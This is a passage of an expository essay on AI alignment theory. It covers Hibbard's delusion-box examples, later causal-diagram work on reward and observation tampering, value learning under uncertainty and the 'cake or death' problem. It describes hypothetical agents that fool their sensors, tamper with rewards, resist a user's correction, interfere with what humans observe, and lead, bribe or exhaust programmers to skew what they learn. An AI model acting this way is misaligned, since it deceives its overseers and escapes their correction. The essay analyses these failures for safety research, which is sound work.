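Hibbard gave two small examples in which every variable is either true or false. In one of them, the environment has three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, and the agent has one sensor, *o*. The agent sets three action variables: *a* is its guess, *b* switches the delusion on, and *c* is what the sensor shows while the delusion is on. The rules are:

- *s*<sub>*t*</sub> equals *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> if *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub> or *v*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is true; otherwise a coin flip decides it.
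- *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the opposite of *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub>.
- *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is true if exactly one of *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub> and *v*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is true.
- *o*<sub>*t*</sub> equals *c*<sub>*t*</sub> if *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is true; otherwise it equals *s*<sub>*t*</sub>.

Together *r* and *v* act as a counter with four states, and both are false in only one of them. So *s* gets a new random value every fourth step and keeps its old value until then. The agent's utility is 1 when its guess from the previous step equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

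Before it pursues that goal, the agent has a training period in which a separate utility function makes it explore and learn a model. During training it can discover that *s* and *o* are different variables. Suppose the sensor has just changed to true. The agent switches the delusion on for a step or two with *c* set to false, and the sensor shows false. When it switches the delusion off, the sensor shows true again. Because *o* was false in the meantime, an adequate model needs another variable that stored the old value. The agent matches the phrase "the environment variable that is observed" to this variable, *s*.

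After training, the agent tries to guess the next value of *s*. On three steps out of four the value stays the same and the guess is right. On the fourth it is right half the time. Expected utility per step is therefore

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=0.875$$

If the agent keeps the delusion on, it can't follow *s*, and its guesses are right only half the time. Had Hibbard defined the utility function over the sensor *o*, the agent could have set *c* equal to its previous guess and been "right" every time:

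| The guess has to match | Delusion off | Delusion always on |
|---|---|---|
| the sensor *o* | 0.875 | 1 |
| the model's variable *s* | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The 0.875 figure assumes that the agent sees the current value of *s* before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's formal framework, the agent acts before it observes in each step, so it would have to guess two steps ahead and would score 0.75. The comparison between the two utility functions has the same result in both cases.

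The agent in this example could still use the box some of the time. It needs to see *s* only once every four steps, just after the coin flip, and it loses nothing by deluding itself on the other three. Hibbard makes a similar point about deterministic environments, which the agent no longer needs to observe once it has an accurate model of them.

Hibbard's other example closes this gap by making the world less predictable. The agent's two sensors show *s* and *v*, but its utility depends on guessing *r*, which neither sensor shows. The sensor readings repeat every seven steps. Two Boolean variables have only four combined states, so the agent can infer that there must be a third variable. Hibbard checked 1,458 simple sets of rules with a short Java program, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. At every step, *s* also has a 1% chance of taking the opposite of its expected value, so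 old observations become less reliable with each step. Hibbard proves that once the agent has learned the right model, it will never switch the delusion on.

### Why the agent has nothing to gain

Hibbard explains both results by saying that the agent has to sharpen its probability estimates to maximize utility, so it has to keep observing. This is true of his examples because both utility functions reward correct guesses, but many utility functions don't. Another one he mentions is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent's expected utility is its probability that John is healthy. Observing John might raise or lower that probability, but the agent can't expect it to change on average, because its present estimate already takes both possibilities into account. Observing him is useful only if it helps the agent choose actions that make him more likely to be healthy.

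Deluding itself doesn't help this agent either. If it programs the box to show a healthy John, it will infer from its model that the box produced the picture, and its estimate of John's health won't change. The main strength of Hibbard's proposal is that a model-based agent can't raise its utility by fooling its sensors, as long as its model represents the fooling correctly. It may still be careless about its sensors when it has nothing to learn from them.

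Hibbard is open about the limits of his evidence. He offers two examples, with no proof that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

### Specifying a goal before the model exists

Hibbard acknowledges a difficulty with this approach. Designers can't refer to the model's variables when they write the utility function, because the agent learns the model later. They must instead write a specification that the agent later matches to some structure in the model. A short phrase is enough in the toy examples, but to specify a person, Hibbard imagines using a name and address, a physical description and some images. He assumes that matching algorithms exist and doesn't discuss how they would work.

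A specification such as "the environment variable that is not observed" matches nothing if the sensors show every variable, and it is ambiguous if they miss two. The agent may then fail or keep searching for a match. Hibbard concludes that his method can't work in an arbitrary environment but should work in the physical world, because designers know a good deal about it. He adds that utility functions of observations have the same difficulty, since nobody can choose a good one without knowing something about the environment. Another problem, which researchers came to call ontology identification, is matching a goal to a model that later changes.

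The model may also be wrong. Hibbard's web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about accidents, but an agent that searches for high utility may also seek out errors in its favor, either in its model or in the match between the model and the specification.

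Even with a correct match, an agent whose utility function refers to people's own judgments can raise its score by changing the people. In his 2015 book, Hibbard called this "corrupting the reward generator". He proposed a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time, so the agent can't raise an outcome's score by altering the people who live through it.

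### Later formal work on tampering

Everitt and colleagues give a more general analysis than Hibbard's examples do. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that function receives, which is the delusion box problem. For each, they ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering is a means to more reward.

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph that marks the agent's decisions and rewards and uses arrows to connect causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If there is no such path, making the agent more intelligent won't create the incentive. If there is a path, it shows only that the incentive is possible.

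In Everitt and colleagues' version of the delusion box, the agent on the grid sees only four nearby squares. By visiting a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Their version of Hibbard's remedy instead bases reward on the agent's belief state, the internal summary of its history it uses to predict what comes next. Because the view is accurate at first and the agent can clear the fakes later, a model trained to predict observations does better if it keeps track of where the real diamond is.

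They found a complication that Hibbard's examples avoid by keeping the model fixed after training. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and its model records this as (0.9, 0.1). After more training, the model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that takes these numbers as input would now encourage the opposite behavior, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its model from changing, or to have the reward function updated to match.

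Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem with an agent that plans as if its current model would choose all its later actions. This agent has no incentive to influence its future models, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The delusion box problem then goes away if two more conditions hold. The reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task, since a belief state can't contain more information than the history it is based on.

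The same approach helps with tampering of the first kind. In another grid, the reward function mistakenly favors rocks over diamonds. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the mistake, or step on tiles that change the rewards directly. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

| Agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | maximizes whatever reward it will observe | makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
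| Agent that foresees changes to its goal | judges the future by its present reward function | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Agent that ignores such changes | does the same, but plans as if it would keep its present goal | lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row is the "realistic" one from the 2016 paper on self-modification, and it resists correction here, a danger described in that paper. The agent in the third row resembles the "ignorant" one, whose indifference to changes in itself looked like a hazard in 2016 but here lets the user fix a mistake. However, the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The result requires that the reward function have no direct effect on the world. If other parties can read the reward function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

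A designer can combine this kind of planning with belief-based rewards, and under the stated assumptions the resulting agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering. This result is stronger than Hibbard's, but the difficulty he named remains, since someone still has to write a reward function that identifies the right thing in the agent's beliefs.

Developers of large neural networks face a related problem called measurement tampering, in which a model manipulates several measurements of an outcome at once, so that the outcome looks good when it isn't. Some researchers hope to detect this by using the model's internal information about the outcome. This is close to Hibbard's idea, but developers must find that information in a network whose variables have no labels.

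More recent work extends the question to people's observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant and a human who may each see only part of the situation. It proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees, even when the human plays optimally and an otherwise equivalent action would leave the human's observations alone. Hibbard's argument that an agent has no reason to fool itself does not rule out the agent interfering with what the people who rely on it see.

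## Agents uncertain about their utility function

The agents described so far each have a single goal, and their designers have to get it right before they switch the agent on. Dewey's third agent, the value learner, starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and has to find out which one is right. In cycle *k* it takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k,\,a_{k+1},\,o_{k+1},\ldots,\,a_m,\,o_m}P_1(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{U}U(h_{1:m})\;P_2(U\mid h_{1:m})\qquad(3)$$

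*P*<sub>1</sub> is the *P* of formulas 1 and 2, the agent's prediction of how the history will go. The inner sum replaces the fixed *U* of formula 2. For each possible complete history, the agent calculates the utility that each candidate utility function in the pool assigns to that history. It multiplies each utility by *P*<sub>2</sub>(*U* | *h*), the probability that the candidate is the right one given everything that happens in the history, and adds up the results.

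*P*<sub>2</sub> takes the complete history as input, including future events. Suppose the agent might ask its programmers a question tomorrow. It scores each future with the probabilities it would have after hearing the answer, so a future in which it asks and acts on the answer can score higher than one in which it guesses. The agent's own actions can therefore affect the weight of each candidate utility function. Armstrong (2015) argues in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that agents of this general kind can have a motive to manipulate what they learn.

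### What counts as evidence about a goal

Formula 3 works with any *P*<sub>2</sub>, and Dewey left the choice open. Instead of writing down the right utility function, designers have to choose a pool of candidate utility functions and write a rule that turns anything the agent might see into a probability for each one. A candidate missing from the pool, or one with a starting probability of zero, never gains any weight. In *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool that includes an adequate function.

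The agent can't correct *P*<sub>2</sub> the way it corrects *P*<sub>1</sub>, because it never observes the quantity it cares about, just like Hay's glider-counting agent. If *P*<sub>2</sub> models sarcasm as sincere praise, the agent will grow increasingly confident in the wrong utility function. Designers can build in doubt about sincerity, but then they must specify how the agent should resolve it.

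*Superintelligence 21* gives an example in which an AI's owner keeps calling various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying "friendly" would only make the word a less reliable clue.

For an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to *U*<sub>1</sub>, which favors a certain action, and 0.5 to *U*<sub>2</sub>, which opposes it. The owner calls the action friendly with probability 0.9 if *U*<sub>1</sub> is right and 0.2 if *U*<sub>2</sub> is right. If the owner calls it friendly, the probability of *U*<sub>1</sub> rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. But if the agent has arranged for the owner to say "friendly" in either case, the word carries no information and the probability stays at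 0.5.

One commenter objected that a machine cannot distinguish a label from the truth. The commenter argued that the shout of "Friendly!" causes something to be a positive example, so extracting the shout by force is a valid way to generalize from the training data. Another commenter replied that the shout makes something a training example without making it the thing the AI is meant to identify. Each commenter describes a possible *P*<sub>2</sub>. If the designers' rule uses 0.9 and 0.2 regardless of why the word was said, forced praise also raises the probability of *U*<sub>1</sub> to 0.82. The value learner has an advantage over the reinforcement learner only if its *P*<sub>2</sub> correctly represents why people say what they say.

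Bostrom describes an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky that aims at such a rule. The AI would treat the programmers' statements about friendliness as hypotheses with a high initial probability, not as definitions. One such hypothesis might be that misleading the programmers is unfriendly. The AI would also model how the programmers came to make each statement, so that it could discount typing errors and, ideally, mistakes in their thinking. The proposal describes well what *P*<sub>2</sub> should achieve but doesn't give a formula for it.

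### The sealed envelope

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines writing a description of some values on a piece of paper and sealing it in an envelope. An agent with human-level intelligence then receives the goal "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The agent doesn't know what is written on the paper, but from what it knows about people, it can infer that the description is more likely to include reducing suffering than covering every lake with plastic bags. It has a strong reason to find out more, because it can pursue almost any goal better once it knows what the goal is. And if it thinks the description probably includes human welfare, it has a reason not to do anything irreversible in the meantime, such as turning the planet into computer hardware.

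The corresponding formula replaces histories with possible worlds *w*:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w}P(w\mid E,a)\sum_{U}U(w)\;P(\mathcal V(U)\mid w)$$

*E* is the agent's evidence so far, and 𝒱(*U*) is the proposition that *U* satisfies the "value criterion", for instance that *U* is the function the paper describes. Bostrom needs the extra symbol because only a claim can be true or probable, and a utility function isn't a claim. A nearly identical formula by Dewey, in the wiki article *value loading*, has *p*(*C*(*u*) | *w*) as its last factor, where *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function. In Dewey's simple example, an AI trusts its programmers completely, so what they have said in a given world determines which function is correct there. Armstrong remarks in *cake or death* that all the subtlety of value learning lies in this factor.

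Dewey's *P*<sub>2</sub> combines working out from the observations what the world is like with deciding which utility function is right in such a world. Bostrom's formula separates these tasks. An intelligent agent needs *P*(*w* | *E*, *a*) anyway, so designers only have to add the criterion and a suitable pool of utility functions. Like Hibbard's model-based utility functions, the criterion also applies to the world rather than to the agent's observations. Forging a photograph of the letter leaves the letter itself unchanged, so it doesn't change which utility function is right.

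Bostrom warns that an agent whose goal is to satisfy the values written in a letter could change the letter. If the goal doesn't specify the time at which the letter's text counts, the agent could replace the text with something easy to satisfy, such as the value that for every integer there should be a larger one. The designers therefore have to specify the time. If they define it by a clock, the agent may conclude that it can change the time by moving the clock's hands.

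A letter is also an unrealistically convenient source of values. Bostrom discusses two other criteria, which he calls half-baked. The first, the "Hail Mary", has the AI pursue whatever superintelligences elsewhere in the universe want, in the hope that some of them share our values. The AI would estimate those wants from its own models, without any contact. But its designers would need a way to detect a superintelligence inside the AI's world model before they know what form that model will take, and the method fails if every civilization relies on it. The second, from Paul Christiano, requires a mathematical specification of a human brain, which nobody has. The AI's utility function would be the one this brain would output after working in a simulated environment with an unlimited computer.

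The forum comment *Could you define the “Cake or Death problem”* raises a more basic objection. The inner sum depends only on *w*, so it is "really just a complicatedly-written utility function". This is correct, and it also applies to formula 3, where the inner sum depends only on the history. Every value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with the fixed function

$$U^{*}(h)=\sum_{U}U(h)\,P_2(U\mid h)$$

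The agent can already learn about its utility function by finding out which world it is in, so it doesn't need the change the comment suggests for this purpose, which is to add the evidence to the condition in the last factor. Dewey's second class of agents already includes every possible behavior, so value learning adds no new behavior to it. Value learning instead offers a method for building *U*, as Hibbard's two steps did.

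### Is there a fact to learn?

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) starts from an old philosophical argument that nothing can learn its final goals. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned that a queen is worth more than a knight, but only as a means to winning, and it will give up its queen if that wins the game. On this argument, learning means correcting something against a standard. If a system corrects a supposedly final goal, the standard it uses is its real final goal, which it hasn't learned.

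On Bostrom's account, learning changes the AI's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself. Petersen points out that the value criterion is then the agent's real final goal. He still thinks "learning" is a fair word for what happens, because people do something similar. One could say that Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* replaced the goal of hoarding money with that of spreading cheer, or that he wanted to be happy all along and was wrong about what happiness required. A final goal can be learnable in this sense if it starts out abstract enough to leave the agent something to discover.

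The agent has a fact to learn if the criterion picks out one utility function. The text in the envelope is an ordinary physical fact, even if the agent never reads it. Bostrom notes that if the possible worlds include every fact that matters to values, then *P*(𝒱(*U*) | *w*) should be 0 or 1 in each of them, and all the agent's uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about the world. *Cake or death* mentions that some moral realists would drop the criterion, since they think the facts about a world already determine which utility function is correct. Everyone else has to choose a criterion, and a vague one like "what people want" may not settle which of two functions is right, however much the agent observes.

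Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that value learning lacks a satisfactory definition of human values. The obvious candidate is a utility function that summarizes a person's choices, but it handles internal conflict poorly. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. In one psychological test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, knowing they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. A utility function fitted to that choice would represent them as preferring fewer treats.

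A record of choices also leaves out the reasons behind them. American law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land, which would have made every flight a series of trespasses. Congress and the Supreme Court decided that ownership stops at some height, which did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. To judge whether such a change respects people's values, one has to know why they cared about owning land.

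These objections are strong against inferring utility functions from choices alone but weaker against formula 3, since a function of whole worlds can take account of an addict's wish to be free of the drug. Sotala tentatively defines human values as concepts that a person finds pleasant or unpleasant because they cover situations that brought reward in the past. But Sotala also describes how a fear of snakes can spread to zoos and then to any occasion that might lead to an invitation to a zoo. An AI that inferred values directly from such feelings could mistake a phobia for something the person cares about.

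### What the agent gains by finding out

Assume now that the designers have solved all these problems, and that an agent must choose one of three options while two utility functions are equally likely to be right:

| Option | Utility if *U*<sub>1</sub> is right | Utility if *U*<sub>2</sub> is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

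The agent takes C, although C isn't the best option under either function. If it could find out which function is right before choosing, it would take A half the time and B half the time, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Finding out raises its expected utility by 0.3, which gives the agent a reason to consult a human who knows the goal.

Less reliable information is worth less. An adviser who names the right function 80% of the time raises the expectation to 0.72. An adviser who is right 60% of the time does not raise it, because C is still at least as good as the alternatives whatever the adviser says.

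Formula 3 averages utilities, not actions, so it avoids a problem raised by a commenter in *Superintelligence 21*. He argued that averaging over goals produces a hybrid that fails whenever a goal is all or nothing, and suggested that children inferring what somebody wants settle on the most likely goal and ignore the others. If half-measures achieve nothing, they have utility near zero under every candidate, so the agent avoids them. The agent chooses C here because C has fairly high utility under both candidates.

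### The problem of comparing scales

Multiplying every value of *U*<sub>2</sub> by 10 makes option B worth 8 and C worth 6 if *U*<sub>2</sub> is right. The expected utilities become 0.5 for A, 4 for B and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.3 for C, so the agent takes B. The rescaled function ranks the options, and every gamble among them, as before, yet the agent now acts almost as if *U*<sub>1</sub> weren't there. The agent chooses C only if the multiplier is between ⅔ and 3.

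The multiplier affects the agent's choice between A and B only while the agent is uncertain which utility function is right.

Bostrom mentions in a note that the candidates' utilities must be comparable and that this is problematic in general. Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) state the problem precisely in *Loudness*. They assume that each hypothesis about the right preferences, which they call a morality, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions on preferences among gambles, which guarantee that some utility function represents the preferences. That function isn't unique, because multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the morality's preferences unchanged. When an agent is uncertain between moralities, adding a constant to one morality's function doesn't affect the agent's choice, but multiplying the function can. MIRI's *New report*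 (2014) presented *Loudness* as the first technical report from a workshop held in May 2014.

To separate what a morality prefers from how heavily it counts, Fallenstein and Stiennon rescale each utility function so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. The original distance between worst and best, *s*(*m*), then moves into the probability. They call the result the "loudness" of morality *m*:

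$$L(m)=\frac{P(m)\,s(m)}{\sum_{m'}P(m')\,s(m')}$$

If an agent replaces probabilities with loudness and uses the rescaled functions, its choices don't change. In the example, *U*<sub>1</sub> has a loudness of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56, and *U*<sub>2</sub> about 0.44. Multiplying *U*<sub>2</sub> by 10 changes these to 0.11 and 0.89. An observer who saw only the agent's choices couldn't tell whether it considered *U*<sub>2</sub> eight times as probable as *U*<sub>1</sub> or merely used a larger scale for *U*<sub>2</sub>.

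Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that people have intuitions about scales like those they have about probabilities, which designers would need if they were to choose the probabilities first and the scales separately. They cite William MacAskill's 2014 thesis, which argues that we can often compare how strongly different moral theories favor something, but they see no basis for such a comparison when an agent is learning another agent's utility function. If one hypothesis is that Alice prefers tea to coffee and another is that she prefers coffee to tea, the data may show which is right, but nothing makes her preference under one hypothesis "twice as strong" as her preference under the other.

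### Ways to fix the scale

The rescaling from 0 to 1 can itself serve as a rule. In the example with equal probabilities, A and B each score 0.5, C scores 0.675, and the agent takes C whatever the multiplier. But each function's scale then depends entirely on its worst and best outcomes. Suppose the list of outcomes also includes a disaster that the agent could never bring about, with utility 0 under *U*<sub>1</sub> and −10 under *U*<sub>2</sub>. The range of *U*<sub>2</sub> grows from 0.8 to 10.8, so the differences among A, B and C shrink to almost nothing on its new scale, and the agent switches to A. If a utility function has no upper or lower limit, the rule can't assign it a scale.

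The problem remains even if the rule covers only outcomes the agent can reach. The agent takes A when the disaster is a real option and C when it isn't, although it would never have chosen the disaster.

A different rule gives every utility function the same variance across outcomes, so that one extreme outcome matters less among many ordinary ones. But variance depends on how much weight each outcome gets, so listing "A on a sunny day" and "A on a rainy day" as separate outcomes may give a different answer from listing A once.

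Designers could also pick two reference outcomes and rescale every candidate utility function so that their utilities differ by 1. This works only if every candidate assigns the two outcomes substantially different utilities. A function that ranges from 0 to 1 and puts the outcomes 0.01 apart is multiplied by 100 and dominates the decision. A function that assigns them equal utility cannot be rescaled this way.

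The agent can avoid comparing utilities across functions by following only the most probable one. If *U*<sub>1</sub> is 51% likely to be correct, the agent would take A and accept a 49% chance of getting nothing, even though C is available. It would also see no benefit in checking whether *U*<sub>1</sub> is correct, because A is already the best choice according to *U*<sub>1</sub>.

I expect any rule to need some judgment about which differences matter, and *Loudness* similarly concludes that, in practice, designers may as well treat choosing a good loudness for each candidate as their task. The problem resembles combining the preferences of different people, which has a large literature. Fallenstein and Stiennon note the important difference that an uncertain agent can gather evidence about which hypothesis is right, while people with conflicting interests can't find out which of them is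 right.

### When it pays to refine one's values

The gain of 0.3 in the example is an instance of a general result. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. With probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* for the candidates *U<sub>i</sub>*, the version for utility functions is

$$\sum_i p_i\max_a U_i(a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_i p_i\,U_i(a)$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects if it learns the correct utility function before acting, and the right side is the utility it expects if it acts first. The two are equal only when the same option is best under every candidate function with positive probability. Rescaling a candidate can change the size of the gain from learning first but can't make it negative. The inequality assumes that learning doesn't itself reduce utility and changes neither the agent's options nor which function is correct.

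The idea of treating one's own utility as unknown is older than Dewey's paper. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, trace it to Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot, who in 1975 modelled agents that learn an unknown value parameter by Bayesian updating. The agent in London and Mohseni's own model has described its options too coarsely, and it refines its values by noticing distinctions it had missed rather than by choosing among finished utility functions.

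In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, each sees two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" therefore covers several different acts, one of which gives both nearly everything they want.

The theorem concerns an agent that splits its best option into two finer ones. Reflection then has strictly positive expected value, provided it has no drawbacks of its own and three conditions hold. The agent's present valuation of the original option must equal the value it expects to assign that option after reflection, there must be some chance that the two finer options differ in value, and each finer option must have a positive probability.

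Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5. She thinks reflection is equally likely to reveal two versions, worth 8 and 2, or to show that every version is worth 5. If she gives the two versions equal weight, the average is 5 either way, as the condition requires. But she can pick the better version, so her expected value is 6.5, the average of 8 and 5. The proof generalizes this step using the fact that the larger of two different numbers always exceeds their weighted average.

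If refinement has a cost, the gain of 1.5 has to be worth it. London and Mohseni also prove that if each round of refinement has the same cost and the expected gains keep shrinking toward zero, the agent should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost.

The theorem's conditions exclude people who suspect that they will talk themselves into something, because such people don't expect their present valuation to match their later one on average. The theorem also assumes that the agent can choose the better version after noticing it, but the arborist's ability to do so depends on the baker. London and Mohseni treat such cases separately, with further assumptions about how the two parties will behave.

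A second theorem bears on the problem of scales. An agent that can't decide how to weigh two values may refine an option and find a version that is better on both. It can then choose that version without an exchange rate between the values. In the example above, if C turned out to have a version worth 1 under *U*<sub>1</sub> and 0.9 under *U*<sub>2</sub>, it would be the best choice at every multiplier. The theorem shows only that this can happen with positive probability, provided the agent's uncertainty already allows for it. An agent whose options still conflict after reflection needs a scale.

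### The contrast with present reward models

Developers of language models commonly learn a goal from human judgments too, but most of them don't use anything like formula 3. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to give each response a score *r* that explains the comparisons. A standard assumption is that a person prefers response *x* to response *y* with probability

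$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}$$

Training usually produces one set of network weights, and so one reward function. The developers then train the language model to score highly on it. This resembles following only the most probable candidate. The comparisons may fit several reward functions that score new responses differently, but a single fitted function doesn't represent those differences, and training the language model to maximize it doesn't reward finding out which function is right.

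Some developers train several reward models and use their average, or subtract a penalty where the models disagree. This can make the result more cautious, but it isn't yet value learning. A fixed average of *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> gives C a score of 0.6 even after the agent has learned that *U*<sub>1</sub> is right, so the information has no value under that average. To gain the extra 0.3, the agent has to keep the candidates separate and update their probabilities as evidence comes in.

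The comparison formula gives scores a scale, on which a difference of 1 means that the person picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. This scale measures how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much they care. Someone who always prefers correct punctuation but hesitates over a serious medical question would produce a larger score difference for the punctuation.

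Comparisons don't determine where zero lies either, since adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such a constant doesn't affect which option has the highest expected utility, but it can change the choice made by a cautious rule that judges each option by its lowest score. That rule selects C from A, B and C. If a model's scores for *U*<sub>2</sub> are all 5 higher, the lowest scores become 1, 0 and 0.6, and the rule selects A.

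Disagreement among reward models is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Models trained on the same comparisons can all make the same mistake, such as rewarding confident answers over correct ones. They will then agree, and uncertainty will appear low even though they are wrong. Dewey's agent has the same weakness if every utility function in its pool shares an error.

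## Agents that manipulate what they learn

Dewey considered in a footnote whether a value learner might steer what it learns. He wrote that the agent cannot purposely raise or lower the probability of any utility function as long as its *P* obeys the axioms of probability.

The axioms do imply something close to this. If the agent takes an action *a* and then makes an observation *o*, the probability it should expect to give *U* afterwards is

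$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,P(U\mid a,o)=P(U\mid a)$$

Once the agent has chosen action *a*, it can't expect the coming observation to raise or lower the probability of *U* on average. But the axioms allow *P*(*U* | *a*) to differ between actions. Dewey's claim also needs the assumption that *U* is independent of *a*, so that *P*(*U* | *a*) = *P*(*U*).

Suppose the designers' rule gives *U*<sub>1</sub> probability 1 if a programmer answers "yes" to a certain question and 0 if the answer is "no". Neutral wording gets a "yes" half the time and leading wording gets one 90% of the time, so *P*(*U*<sub>1</sub> | neutral) is 0.5 and *P*(*U*<sub>1</sub> | leading) is 0.9. The agent breaks no axiom with either wording, but it can raise the probability of *U*<sub>1</sub> by 0.4 if it chooses the leading one.

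Armstrong lists other ways an agent could manipulate what it learns. It could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, bribe them, or take over the channel and send itself the answers. It could also exploit inconsistencies in people's judgments. Most people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person than to pushing a person in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalizes from simple examples could ask only about whichever case gives the answer it wants.

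### Cake or death

Armstrong's main thought experiment takes its name from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it should bake a cake or kill people. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions: *u*<sub>c</sub>, which counts cakes, and *u*<sub>d</sub>, which counts deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is right. Asking uses no resources, and the answer will remove the agent's uncertainty.

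If the agent doesn't ask, it stays undecided between the two values. Baking one cake then scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and killing three people scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people. If it asks, it will bake a cake after one answer and kill three people after the other. A naive agent scores these future acts by its present values, as 0.5 and 1.5. The answers are equally likely, so asking has an expected score of 1. This is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

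Bostrom's and Dewey's version of the formula weights each utility function by the probability that it is correct in a given world *w*. The naive agent makes the easy mistake of using the probability given its present evidence and its action. That probability is 0.5 for both functions in every world, even one in which the programmer has just said "cake". With the right weights, a cake counts as 1 where cake is correct, and three deaths count as 3 where death is correct. Asking therefore has an expected utility of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the agent asks.

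In an example from *Value learners and wireheading*, a drone has to deliver a sandwich to you at home or at work and can find out where you are for a small penalty. The two destinations are equally good by its present values, so finding out seems to bring no benefit. The drone accepts the penalty only if it scores the delivery by the values it will have once it knows where you are.

This is consistent with the argument that an agent should judge the future by its present utility function, which stops a realistic agent from rewriting its goal. A value learner's present utility function is the complete *U*\* from formula 3, which includes how each piece of evidence will change the weights. The naive agent keeps today's weights and ignores how evidence will change them.

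An agent with the naive error may not only refuse to ask but also remove its own ability to learn values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. It currently gives a high rating to outcomes full of animatronic figures that imitate happy people. Its world model predicts that more training data would lower this rating and lead it to build fewer figures. If it can remove the part of itself that learns values, it may rate that action highest. Soares doubts that protecting sections of code would stop a system powerful enough to model and modify itself. In his view, the system should instead give the removal a low rating from the start, but he knew of no complete proposal for building such a system.

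### When the agent foresees the answer

Using the right weights fixes the naive error but leaves a subtler one. Suppose the agent works out in advance that its programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay at 50–50, because the designers' rule changes them only when the programmer answers. It can then score 1.5 by killing three people, so it avoids asking.

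When cake is the easier option, the agent instead has a motive to ask, even though it already expects the answer. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up to 1.5 to ask.

| How the agent scores the future | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By present values, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |
| By future values, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
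| By future values, expects "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, but with three cakes or one death available | 3 | 1.5 |

A commenter on *cake or death* objected that an agent able to foresee the answer must already know which world it is in. In Armstrong's examples, though, a world contains only what actually happens, so a world in which nobody asks contains no answer. The commenter was used to a different definition, in which a possible world also specifies what would happen under each of the agent's strategies. The problem disappears under that definition, as long as the designers' rule ties the right utility function to what the programmer *would* say. Armstrong and three colleagues based a formal definition on much the same idea in 2020.

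### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong looked for a condition on the agent's probabilities, and he started from how ordinary beliefs behave. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether *o* is true, and *o* bears on some hypothesis *h*. Its probability for *h* will become *P*(*h* | *o*) or *P*(*h* | ¬*o*), and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, equals

$$P(h\mid o)P(o)+P(h\mid\neg o)P(\neg o)=P(h\wedge o)+P(h\wedge\neg o)=P(h)$$

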